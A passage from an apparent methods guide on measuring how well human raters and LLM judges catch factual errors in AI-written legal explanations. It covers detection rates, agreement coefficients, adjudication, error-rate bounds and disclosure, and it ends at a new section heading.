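Suppose a rater catches 8 of 20 planted errors. The estimated detection rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 64 percent. If the true rate were 19 percent, the rater would catch eight or more errors in only about one in 40 such tests, and catching eight or fewer would be equally rare if the true rate were 64 percent.

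Twenty errors are therefore enough to show that a rater misses many errors, but not to compare two raters who catch 8 and 11. They are also too few to compare types of error, since four types would have only five examples each. If a rater catches 40 errors out of 100, the interval narrows to about 30 to 50 percent. One person would probably become suspicious after so many false explanations, but five raters could each check a different 20. The result would then be the raters' average detection rate, which may differ a lot from any one rater's.

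False alarm rates are just as uncertain. If a rater wrongly flags one of 20 sound explanations, the false alarm rate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent.

### Acting on any flag or on a majority

How a panel combines its raters' reports can matter more than how good each rater is. Suppose three raters each catch 40 percent of errors, and that whether one catches an error has no bearing on whether the others do. All three miss it with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. If the researcher acts on any flag, the panel catches the rest:

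$$1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$$

Under a majority rule, at least two raters have to flag the error. Exactly two of them can do so in three ways, and all three can do so in one:

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

The same formulas give the false alarms if each rater wrongly flags 5 percent of sound explanations:

| Rule | Errors caught | Sound explanations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 40% | 5% |
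| Any flag from three raters | 78% | 14% |
| At least two flags from three raters | 35% | 0.7% |

When raters miss more than half the errors, a majority vote of three catches fewer errors than a single rater and costs three times as much. If one rater's detection rate is *p*, a majority of three catches 3*p*² − 2*p*³ of the errors, which is greater than *p* only when *p* is above one half. Most of the *BMJ* reviewers would have been below that level, and the doctors in MEDEC were above it.

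A study that takes the median of three accuracy scores is in effect using a majority rule, even if it doesn't say so, because the median discards a low score from the only rater who found the error. Hosking and colleagues used the most common answer among the crowdworkers who had judged a text, normally four people, and averaged tied answers. If the crowdworkers missed errors independently and raised no false alarms, a combined detection rate of 21 percent for the ordinary texts would mean that each of them caught about 30 percent. The rule may therefore have hidden some of the errors that individual crowdworkers noticed.

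Suppose a publisher has 100 explanations, ten of which contain a serious error. If it held back every explanation that at least one rater flagged, it would stop about eight of the ten, along with 13 sound ones, and a lawyer would have to check all 21. If it held back only those that a majority of raters flagged, it would stop almost no sound explanations but would miss six or seven of the ten with errors.

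The extra checking is worth it for most legal explanations, because the intended readers are unlikely to catch what the panel misses. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, asked people in the UK without legal expertise how willing they were to act on legal advice. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's.

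Acting on a flag from any single rater becomes impractical if raters raise too many false alarms. If each of three raters wrongly flagged 25 percent of sound explanations, roughly the rate implied for the MEDEC doctors, 58 percent of sound explanations would get at least one flag. Requiring a written reason for each flag should lower that figure.

### When raters miss the same errors

The 78 percent assumes that raters miss errors independently, but some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose half the errors are easy, such as a wrong year, and each rater catches 70 percent of them. The other half are hard, such as a missing exception, and each rater catches only 10 percent. One rater still catches 40 percent overall. Three raters together catch 97 percent of the easy errors but only 27 percent of the hard ones:

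| Raters' misses | Caught with any flag | Caught by a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with all errors equally hard | 78% | 35% |
| Half the errors easy and half hard | 62% | 41% |
| Everyone catches and misses the same errors | 40% | 40% |

In general, if a rater has probability *dᵢ* of catching error *i*, then *k* raters whose misses are otherwise independent will catch this share of *m* errors with any flag:

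$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-d_i)^k\right]$$

For the same average detection rate, the share of errors that at least one rater catches is highest when all the errors are equally hard to spot. An estimate that assumes raters miss errors independently is therefore too high for most panels. If all three raters catch the same errors, the panel finds no more than one rater would alone.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found both effects in a test of AI systems. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several models and commercial tools review them. The best system caught 71, and the others caught 22 more, for a total of 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Human raters may miss different kinds of errors.

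A planted-error test can show whether raters tend to miss the same errors, provided the whole panel judges the same altered explanations. If three raters each catch 40 percent of the errors and their misses are independent, all three should miss about four of 20. If all three miss 12, the overlap is almost certainly not due to chance. The researcher can then look at what those errors have in common. If most are dropped exceptions, one rater could read the statute first and then check whether the explanation covers each part of it. If most are outdated rules, the panel may need someone who practices in that field.

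### Estimating misses without planting errors

Comparing two raters' reports on the same explanations also gives a rough detection rate. Suppose Rater A finds 12 real errors, Rater B finds 10, and six of these are the same. Rater A found six of the 10 errors B found, which suggests a detection rate of 60 percent, and Rater B found six of A's 12, which suggests 50 percent. If A's 12 errors are 60 percent of the total, there were about 20. The two raters found 16 different errors, so about four remain.

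The method requires nothing extra, but it underestimates the number of missed errors when raters notice the same easy ones. Suppose there are 100 errors, half easy and half hard, with the same chances of detection as before. Each rater finds about 40, and about 25 of those are the same. The calculation gives a total of 40 × 40 / 25, or 64, instead of 100. It also gives each rater a detection rate of 63 percent instead of 40. Planting errors avoids this problem because the researcher knows how many there are.

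## Measuring agreement and reading the scores

The researcher has to work out how closely the raters agreed and how many of the explanations could be false, given their scores. Both are harder to determine when nearly every score is high.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts on which two raters gave the same answer. If two lawyers each pass or flag 100 explanations and give the same answer on 92, their raw agreement is 92 percent. Agreement coefficients correct this figure for chance in different ways.

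### The main coefficients

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who choose between categories. It compares the raw agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa derives *pₑ* from how often each rater gave each answer. If both lawyers pass 96 percent of the texts, they would both pass the same text about 92 percent of the time by chance alone (0.96 × 0.96). Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two answers on an ordered scale are close, and Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters.

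Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*Dₒ* is the average disagreement between raters on the same text, and *Dₑ* is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole study. Alpha works with any number of raters, any kind of scale, and missing ratings. It would suit LegalStories, where the panel changed between batches.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. It has several versions. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) say the choice depends on whether the same raters score every text, whether those raters represent a larger group, whether the figure should describe one rater's scores or the panel's average, and whether raters must give the same scores or only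 rank the texts alike.

The choice between the "consistency" and "agreement" versions of the intraclass correlation can change the result a lot. If one rater gives three texts 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, the consistency version is 1.00 and the agreement version is 0.67. A study of accuracy needs the agreement version, because a 4 and a 3 stand for different numbers of errors.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, gives it as:

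$$p_e = \frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\pi_q(1-\pi_q)$$

*Q* is the number of possible answers, and *π_q* is the share of all ratings that were answer *q*. AC2 adds weights for ordered answers.

| Coefficient | Answers it fits | Raters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, or ordered answers with weights | Two | Falls when nearly all the answers are the same |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any kind | Two or more, with gaps allowed | The same, and it mixes strictness with random error |
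| Intraclass correlation | Scores treated as numbers | Preferably three or more, with at least 30 texts | Many versions, which give different results |
| AC1 | Categories | Two or more | Can stay high when raters share no errors |
| AC2 | Ordered answers or numbers | Two or more | The same, and it gives a lot of credit for near misses |

Researchers often describe kappa values with words such as "moderate" or "substantial." Geijer and colleagues warn against using the same words for AC1. They also warn against comparing kappa values between studies, because kappa depends heavily on how common each answer was.

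### When 92 percent agreement includes no shared error

Suppose the two lawyers' answers on the 100 explanations were as follows:

| | Lawyer B passes | Lawyer B flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer A passes** | 92 | 4 |
| **Lawyer A flags** | 4 | 0 |

Each lawyer passed 96 texts and flagged four. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.96² + 0.04², or 0.923, which is slightly more than the raw agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.923}{1 - 0.923} \approx -0.04$$

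For AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.96 × 0.04, or 0.077:

$$AC1 = \frac{0.92 - 0.077}{1 - 0.077} \approx 0.91$$

Alpha is also about −0.04. The lawyers agreed no better than chance by one measure and almost perfectly by another, even though they never flagged the same text. If all eight flags were correct, each lawyer missed at least half of the errors.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call it a paradox that kappa can be low when raters' agreement is high, and present AC1 as a way around it. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a 2013 study of personality disorders that Gwet co-wrote, makes the same case with real diagnoses. Four pairs of raters agreed on schizoid personality disorder in 88 to 100 percent of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.57, while the lowest AC1 was 0.76, closer to the raw agreement. Gwet objects to kappa because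 its estimate of chance agreement can approach 1, when in his view it should never exceed 0.5.

Kappa is also unstable when flags are rare. If the lawyers had flagged one text in common while still flagging four each, kappa would have risen from −0.04 to 0.22.

But AC1 has a more serious problem in a study of factual accuracy. The next table keeps raw agreement at 92 percent and changes only how many flags the lawyers share:

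| Both pass | Only one flags | Both flag | Kappa | AC1 | Share of each lawyer's flags that the other also raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 8 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0% |
| 88 | 8 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 50% |
| 46 | 8 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |

AC1 is almost the same for lawyers who share none of their flags as for lawyers who share half, and it is lowest for the pair who share the most. It counts agreement to pass a text as good evidence of careful judgment. That may be reasonable if the researcher already knows that almost all the texts are sound, but accuracy studies are usually done to find out whether they are. The safest course is to publish the share of flags that both raters raised, along with the four counts, from which readers can calculate any coefficient.

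### Uniformly high scores in recent legal studies

The same pattern appears in real ratings. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), a language model divided Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarized each one. Two annotators with PhDs in tax law scored the output for the same 20 judgments from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Their average scores ranged from 4.32 to 5.00, and AC2 was at least 0.93 for every quality. But kappa was −0.11 for the form of the summaries, meaning their readability and legal wording.

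The two annotators gave the same score for form to 22 of 28 summaries. The published averages show that one annotator gave a 4 to four of the other six, the second gave a 4 to the remaining two, and every other score was a 5. They never marked down the same summary, just as the two lawyers never flagged the same text. The annotators agreed somewhat better on correctness, defined as a summary containing nothing absent from the judgment, with a kappa of about 0.35 and an AC2 of 0.97.

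AC2 could hardly have been low in this study, because the weights count a one-point difference on a five-point scale as 94 percent agreement. If two raters used only 4s and 5s, in equal numbers, and disagreed about every text, AC2 would still be 0.88. Piccioli and colleagues regard kappa as uninformative for such uniform scores, but they published it in an appendix, which lets readers see the problem with AC2.

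Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three senior law students judge OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court decides such cases in four steps. For each step, the students marked whether the model's analysis included it and scored its thoroughness against the court's own reasoning. They also scored each analysis for conciseness:

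| What the students judged | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a step was present | 97% identical | Fleiss' kappa 0.14 |
| Thoroughness, from 1 to 5 | 87% within one point | Alpha 0.09 |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 5 | 91% within one point | Alpha 0.11 |

Raina and colleagues conclude that agreement was strong and that the coefficients are low only because almost every rating was high. This is convincing for whether a step was present, since the students were unanimous on all but 11 of 240 judgments. It is less convincing for thoroughness, where scores averaged about 4.2 with a standard deviation of almost 1. A distribution of 47 percent 5s, 34 percent 4s, 13 percent 3s and the rest lower would produce roughly that average and spread. Two people assigning scores at random in those proportions would be within one point of each other about 78 percent of the time, so the observed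 87 percent is only a modest improvement.

All three students ranked the three sets of instructions given to the model in the same order. Their average scores may therefore be good enough to compare the instructions, even though a single student's score for a single analysis is unreliable.

A low alpha can also mean that raters plainly disagreed. Beauchemin and colleagues report an alpha of 0.10 for Quebec law students who rated simplified insurance clauses, almost the same as for thoroughness in the human-rights study. But the students gave the same score only 26 percent of the time, on a ten-point scale, so the two situations differed in a way that the coefficients alone don't show.

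Raw agreement also needs a close look, because researchers can define it generously. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that at least two of three biomedical experts chose the same answer to 92 percent of multiple-choice questions about cancer research. If three people pick at random from four answers, at least two will match 62.5 percent of the time. Alpha was 0.34, and the researchers then replaced it with measures of their own.

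### Carelessness or a different standard

Agreement coefficients don't show why raters disagreed. One rater may have overlooked a sentence, or both may have read it carefully but applied different standards. More attention would fix only the first problem.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found a clear case of examiners applying different standards in a mock Thai bar exam. Three qualified examiners graded the same 15 answers, five to each of three questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. All had the question, the official answer and the Bar Council's grading rules, and none saw the others' scores. Alpha was 0.36 overall, 0.75 for the ten answers to two of the questions, and −0.34 for the five answers to the third. The negative value means that the examiners' scores for the same answer differed more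 than scores picked at random would.

The question concerned a company's dealings with outsiders who act in good faith. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the statute that decided the point. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns at most 1 point if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good," but the rules don't say which label applies when the decisive section is missing. One examiner treated the omission as fatal. The other two thought that the candidates had explained the substance well enough:

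| Average score | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers that omitted the section | 1.33 | 6.67 | 7.17 |
| The other 12 answers | 5.50 | 6.25 | 6.08 |

The paper's abstract describes all five answers to the question as contested, but only three had this omission. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the split to the rules, not the examiners. The examiners noticed the same omission and disagreed only about how to classify it, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap of more than five points. General severity doesn't explain it either, because Examiner A was only slightly stricter on the other answers.

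The evidence comes from just three answers to one question, and only one examiner held the stricter view, so nobody knows how common that view is among Thai examiners. The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The examiners sometimes disagreed on other answers too. Examiner A gave one of them a 0, and the other two examiners gave it a 4 and a 3.

Dropping Examiner A would have raised alpha from 0.36 to 0.76, but it would also have removed the only sign that the rules had a gap. The researchers chose not to have the examiners practice together beforehand, because discussion would have hidden the difference they wanted to study. Most rating studies aim for agreement instead, and should look for such gaps during calibration, when there is still time to add a rule.

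The pattern of disagreement often shows its cause. Careless mistakes tend to be scattered and go in both directions, while raters with different standards disagree in the same direction whenever a certain feature appears. In the Italian study, for example, the annotators each listed the legal issues in the 20 shared judgments before looking at the model's list. One listed 47 issues and the other 37, and all 37 were among the 47. If both had been careless, each would probably have missed something the other found, so it is more likely that one had a lower threshold for what counts as a separate issue.

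The researcher can also ask raters to score a few of the same texts again some weeks later. A rater who gives the same score probably holds a settled view, while one who changes it may have been careless the first time or may find the instructions unclear.

### Adjudication and the original ratings

In adjudication, the raters or a further expert settle a disagreement. The right method depends on the cause:

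| Cause | Example from the explanations discussed earlier | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | One rater did not notice "a high chance" in the chair story | Show both raters the passage and the definition |
| Different sources | One rater relied on the rule in force before a court overruled it | Look up the law for the stated date and place |
| Different standards | Both raters saw "a high chance," but one called it minor and the other serious | Clarify the rule, then apply it to every text with the same feature |
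| Unsettled law | Each rater cites a court that supports a different reading | Record the point as unsettled and keep both views |

The adjudicator should see each rater's reasons but not the names of the raters or the model. As in calibration, raters who settle a disagreement by discussion should rely on legal authority, and someone should record which authority they relied on.

An adjudicator should review some of the texts on which raters agreed, as well as the disputed ones. In the example of the 100 explanations, an adjudicator who read only the eight disputed texts would miss any error that both lawyers had overlooked in the 92 they passed. Reading a random sample of the agreed texts gives some idea of how many such errors remain.

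Averaging raters' scores is a poor substitute for adjudicating their disagreements. Beauchemin and colleagues averaged their five students' scores for legal meaning. If three students gave a clause 8 (accurate) and two gave it 1 (obviously wrong), the final score of 5.2 would fall in the band for "imprecise" clauses, although no student thought the clause imprecise.

The researcher should save the original ratings before adjudication begins and calculate agreement from them, because agreement after a successful discussion is always 100 percent. The original ratings also show how many errors each rater caught alone, and whether acting on a flag from any one rater would have worked better than a majority vote. They preserve the outvoted rater's judgment in case a court later shows it was right.

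Publishing the ratings lets others make these checks. Akarajaradwong and colleagues released the 150 exam answers from their study, along with the examiners' scores and 1,164 comments. Piccioli and colleagues released their annotations and the code that produces their results. Raters should agree in advance to publication, and ID numbers can replace their names.

### What an average hides

GPT-4's stories in LegalStories had an average factuality score of 4.56. If all 101 stories had scored close to 4.56, there would be little to worry about. But 90 texts that average 4.7 and ten that average 3.3 also produce 4.56:

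$$\frac{90 \times 4.7 + 10 \times 3.3}{100} = 4.56$$

Ratings of 5, 4 and 1 from a text's three raters average 3.3, so each of the ten low scores could reflect a serious error that one rater found. The published standard deviation of 0.69 doesn't rule this out, because differences of this size between texts would account for only about 0.42. A reader needs each text's lowest score as well as its average to find texts with such a split.

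The method of averaging also affects the score. Across 35 judgments in the Italian study, the model found 69.9 percent of all the legal issues on one annotator's lists, but an average of 86.3 percent per judgment. The first figure is lower because the model missed many issues in a few difficult judgments, and those judgments count for more when all the issues are pooled.

The same choice arises when experts check explanations claim by claim. Pooling all the claims gives the share that are false, while averaging by explanation gives the mean share of false claims per explanation.

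Claims from the same explanation are also related, since one misunderstanding can produce several errors. Piccioli and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole judgments. Treating every claim as independent would usually make the intervals too narrow.

### What it means to find no errors

Sometimes raters find no errors at all. The true error rate could still be well above zero, and a short calculation shows how far.

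Suppose a share *p* of a model's explanations is wrong, and raters who notice every error check *n* of them, chosen at random. All *n* will be sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 clean checks this gives 13.9 percent, and for 101 it gives 2.9 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answers.

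Real raters miss errors. If they catch only a share *d* of the wrong explanations, each check turns up an error with probability *dp* instead of *p*, so the limit becomes:

$$p = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{d}$$

The table uses the sample sizes from LegalStories and two detection rates from the section on missed errors, 40 percent for one rater and 78 percent for three independent raters when the researcher acts on any flag:

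| Clean checks | Raters catch every error | Raters catch 78% | Raters catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 18% | 35% |
| 101 | 3% | 4% | 7% |

If raters who catch 40 percent of errors find none in 20 explanations, as many as one explanation in three could still be wrong. This figure does not come from LegalStories, whose raters gave scores but did not report whether they had found any false statements.

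The detection rate is an estimate too. If a rater caught 8 of 20 planted errors in a test, the true rate could be as low as 19 percent, and the limit after 101 clean checks would then be 15 percent instead of 7. A careful study would report both limits.

These limits describe what the model would write for similar topics. A publisher who plans to release only the 101 explanations the raters checked needs a different calculation. If *m* of those explanations are wrong and raters miss each one with probability 0.6, they miss all *m* with probability 0.6ᵐ. That is 7.8 percent for five errors and 4.7 percent for six, so at 95 percent confidence at most five of the 101 are wrong.

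Showing that fewer than 1 percent of explanations are wrong requires 299 checks that find no errors if raters catch every error, or about 750 if they catch 40 percent of errors. Even with perfect raters, one confirmed error in 101 checks raises the upper limit on the error rate from 2.9 to 4.6 percent.

### What a study should disclose

Other researchers can check a study only if they know how it worked, and they often don't. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) describes a search for human evaluations of language technology that other laboratories could repeat. Only 13 percent of the papers had low enough barriers to repetition and enough obtainable information. The team chose some of these experiments to repeat, then found flaws in all but one of those it chose.

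Even a precise description of an evaluation can leave out details needed to repeat it. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) reports an attempt to repeat an evaluation of a program that detects translation errors. The original paper described the experiment precisely, but the new team had difficulties and needed strong support from the original researchers to finish. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), which repeated an evaluation of fact-checking explanations, names poorly defined criteria and too little rater training as common flaws in such studies.

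The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a standard form for recording these details. Shimorina and Belz (2021) introduced it in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* and designed each form to cover one experiment, even if the raters judge several qualities. Belz and Thomson (2024) revised it in *HEDS 3.0* after using it in many experiments, including repeat studies, so that different people would fill it in more consistently.

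*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects 20 of the datasheet's questions and notes that researchers can answer most of the form before a study starts. The questions cover how the researchers chose the texts, who the raters were, what training they had, what they saw and how quickly they had to work. One asks about quality assurance, but none asks specifically how many errors the raters miss or which date and place the law comes from. A study of legal explanations should add those points:

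| What to disclose | Details |
|---|---|
| Explanations | The model and its version, the instructions it received, and how the researchers chose the texts |
| Source texts and law | The source texts themselves, who checked them, and the date and place whose law applies |
| Raters | Degree, license, jurisdiction and field, how the researchers verified them, and any connection to the research team |
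| Task | The exact form and instructions, the training, the time allowed and taken, and whether raters could do research |
| Assignment | How many people rated each text, and which rater scored which texts |
| Agreement | Raw agreement, a named coefficient with its version and confidence interval, and the table of counts, all from before any discussion |
| Scores | The number of texts at each level, and the lowest score for each text |
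| Errors | Every confirmed error with its severity and authority, and the highest error rate the results allow |
| Missed errors | The detection rate and the false alarm rate, with the number of planted errors and sound texts behind them |
| Gaps and changes | Texts that nobody could judge, ratings the researchers excluded, how they settled disagreements, and any departure from the plan |

Researchers who fill in a datasheet early need to update it at the end. Beauchemin and colleagues included a completed datasheet in their paper, which few legal studies do. But they left "For preregistration" in the field for a link to the paper and "N/A" in the field for a website with the study's materials, although the paper links to a public repository.

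## Using AI models alongside or in place of raters

Expert time is the main cost of a rating study, so researchers increasingly give part of the work to a language model. The model can propose claims and sources for a person to check, or screen the explanations so that people see only the doubtful ones. It can also score the explanations on its own, as an LLM judge, after researchers have compared its scores with people's. The model's mistakes can do more harm when people read fewer of the explanations.

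### Proposing claims and sources

A model can do the slow parts of a claim-by-claim check, which are splitting the text into claims and finding the authorities. The rater still decides whether each claim is true.

A model's checks depend heavily on the quality of the records it searches. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether four models noticed outdated references to RFCs, the documents that set technical standards for the internet. When the models received the relevant line from a correct record of replaced documents, they caught 47 or 48 of 48 faults. GPT-5.5's false alarms about older documents still in force fell from eight in 48 to none. But a simple lookup in the same record would also have caught every fault. For a legal explanation, the equivalent record is a citator, so a rater should see the citator's entry for each case, not just the model's opinion that the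 case is still good law.

### Whether the model's verdict sways the rater

A rater who sees that the model has approved a claim may stop looking for errors, just as graders drift toward a grade they have already seen. This would inflate the raters' measured agreement with the model. Nagl recommends that examiners form a view before they see a model's grade, and notes that nobody has tested whether examiners would correct a confident but wrong grade.

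*WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labeled what sentences in several languages reveal about the speaker, showed people the model's labels only after they had made their own first judgment. The model could still help by finding examples they had overlooked, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" under the label "vegetarian."

Ratings influenced by a model's suggestions can also distort later research. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) examines what happens when researchers treat such labels as the correct answers when testing models. A model could then get credit for matching its own suggestions.

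A rating form can reduce the influence of a model's verdicts on raters by showing the explanation alone first, then the model's claims and sources, and its verdicts last. The form should save the rater's answers from each stage. To measure the verdicts' influence, researchers can plant errors that the model approves and show its verdicts at the start to a random half of the raters. If those raters catch fewer of the errors than the other half, the verdicts are swaying them.

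### Screening for doubtful explanations

A screening model can raise false alarms, which waste experts' time, or miss errors, which then reach readers because no person checks the text. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) tested answers about Canadian case law and found that about 60 percent of the errors flagged by an LLM judge were false alarms in which the judge was too strict, usually because it penalized conversational or connecting text that wasn't in the source documents.

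Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, give figures for both kinds of mistake. American attorneys wrote 413 legal research questions, each with a rubric of yes-or-no items that a correct answer must satisfy. To choose a judge, the team had three attorneys and three models score 341 items from 45 answers. The majority of the attorneys failed 110 items and passed 231. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

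| Judge | Failed items that the judge passed | Passed items that the judge failed | Kappa with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19 of 110 (17%) | 24 of 231 (10%) | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 110 (9%) | 33 of 231 (14%) | 0.726 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 110 (10%) | 35 of 231 (15%) | 0.708 |

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4, mainly because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. That makes it a sensible choice for estimating an average score, but it would be the worst of the three for screening because it missed almost twice as many failures as the others. These figures aren't detection rates for false statements, since an answer can also fail an item by leaving something out.

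People should also rate a random sample of the explanations that the model approved, to estimate how many errors it let through.

### LEXAM and the alternative annotator test

Before a model scores alone, researchers need to show that it can stand in for a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts. For numerical scores from three experts, it works as follows:

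1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each text, see whether the judge or the left-out expert scored closer to the other two experts.
3. Test whether the judge was closer significantly more often than the left-out expert.
4. Repeat this for each expert, with a correction for running several tests.

The AI judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts. Researchers can allow it to do slightly worse than a person because it is cheaper.

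*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to exam questions from the University of Zurich's law faculty. Three experts with Swiss master's degrees in law scored 50 model-written answers from 0 to 10. Their weighted kappa was 0.49, and their scores for the same answer differed by an average of almost two points. The judge's score was the lowest of those given by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B. When each expert was left out in turn, the judge was closer than that expert to the other two experts' scores on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. It therefore beat all three experts, even with no allowance for its lower cost.

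The test is easier to pass when the experts disagree. Let *T* again be the variance in the texts' real quality and *E* the variance of one expert's errors. If the errors are independent, the left-out expert's score differs from the average of the other two with a variance of:

$$E + \frac{E}{2}$$

Now imagine a judge that ignores the answers and always gives the overall average score. Its variance is:

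$$T + \frac{E}{2}$$

The judge that ignores the answers is typically closer whenever *T* is smaller than *E*, that is, when a single expert's reliability is below 0.5. Weighted kappa is roughly equivalent to that reliability, so in LEXAM such a judge would have about tied with the experts. The real judge won about 70 percent of the comparisons, which is good evidence that it was responding to the quality of the answers. But it compared the answers with a professor's model answer and scored their legal reasoning as a whole, so the result doesn't show how well it finds false statements.

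*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test for studies with changing panels, such as LegalStories. The test repeatedly draws at least three human ratings per text, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement in the mixed and all-human panels. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10 percent. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35 percent of model-dataset combinations, or 47 percent with the best instructions for each. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes the test for grading law exams still needs testing on explanations.

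### Agreement with a majority and agreement between individuals

All three AI judges in *Legal Research Bench* agreed with the attorneys' majority more closely than the attorneys agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.73 against 0.64. A majority of three is a more reliable target than a single attorney, because the other two can outvote one who makes a mistake. The higher kappas therefore don't establish that the judges did better than an attorney.

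According to the published figures, pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4 percent of the items on average, so all three agreed on about 256 items and split two to one on about 85. By this calculation, an average attorney agreed with the majority on about 92 percent of the items, compared with 87.4 percent for GPT-5.4. This comparison favors the attorneys because each attorney's own vote helps form the majority.

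The fairest comparison would be between GPT-5.4 and one attorney at a time. The figures show only that it agreed with individual attorneys on 79 to 87 percent of items, depending on how it scored the 85 items on which the attorneys disagreed. It could have done slightly better or slightly worse than an attorney.

Other AI judges have agreed more closely with experts. In *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in simulated legal consultations, a panel of AI judges agreed with human legal experts on 95.5 percent of 422 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.85.

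### What a rubric adds, and what the judge still misses

In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) had models state the legal rule contained in paragraphs from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A final-year law student and a researcher with a PhD in law rated 100 of these statements. Following a rubric, they checked that each statement had the parts of a legal rule, scored qualities such as fidelity to the source from 1 to 3, and then gave an overall score.

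GPT-OSS, an open model, rated the statements using the same steps. Its agreement with the two experts, measured by AC1, was 0.91 and 0.93, but fell to 0.85 when it gave an overall score without the intermediate steps. The experts rated statements from well-established cases higher overall than those from recent ones (2.66 against 2.35), while GPT-OSS showed no significant difference. The experts' preference came mainly from conciseness and from how well the statements stood apart from their sources. Their fidelity scores were almost the same for both groups, so GPT-OSS's failure to reproduce the preference is little evidence about how well it judges accuracy.

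The high agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy. The experts' fidelity scores averaged 2.95 out of 3, so a judge that gave every statement a 3 would have matched at least 95 percent of them. Two other models tested as judges gave every statement the top score.

In *GradeLegal*, a study of German law exams, Nagl describes a larger gain from task-specific guidance. Adding the sample solution and grading scheme raised the judge's weighted kappa with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. But the same additions lowered agreement for another model, GPT-5.1.

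### When the judge approves failed work

A judge can have detailed criteria and the right answer and still miss fundamental errors. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, give a clear example from the Polish appeals-board exam. The official committee graded judgments that three models had written in a dispute over a public contract. GPT-4o then graded them too, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis:

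| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total, out of 100 | GPT-4o's total | Committee's score for legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o's score for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, and the committee would have disqualified all three judgments for cardinal errors whatever their scores. GPT-4o barely distinguished Bielik's fragmentary draft from the other two. The committee and GPT-4o mostly agreed about language, which counted for only 10 points, so GPT-4o may have scored the judgments on form rather than substance.

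This test covered one old AI judge and three texts about one case. The committee knew that AI had written the texts, which may have lowered its scores. But the Czech experiment with "AI-generated" labels found an effect of about half a point out of five, which is far too small to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points out of 100.

### Judges that side with the majority

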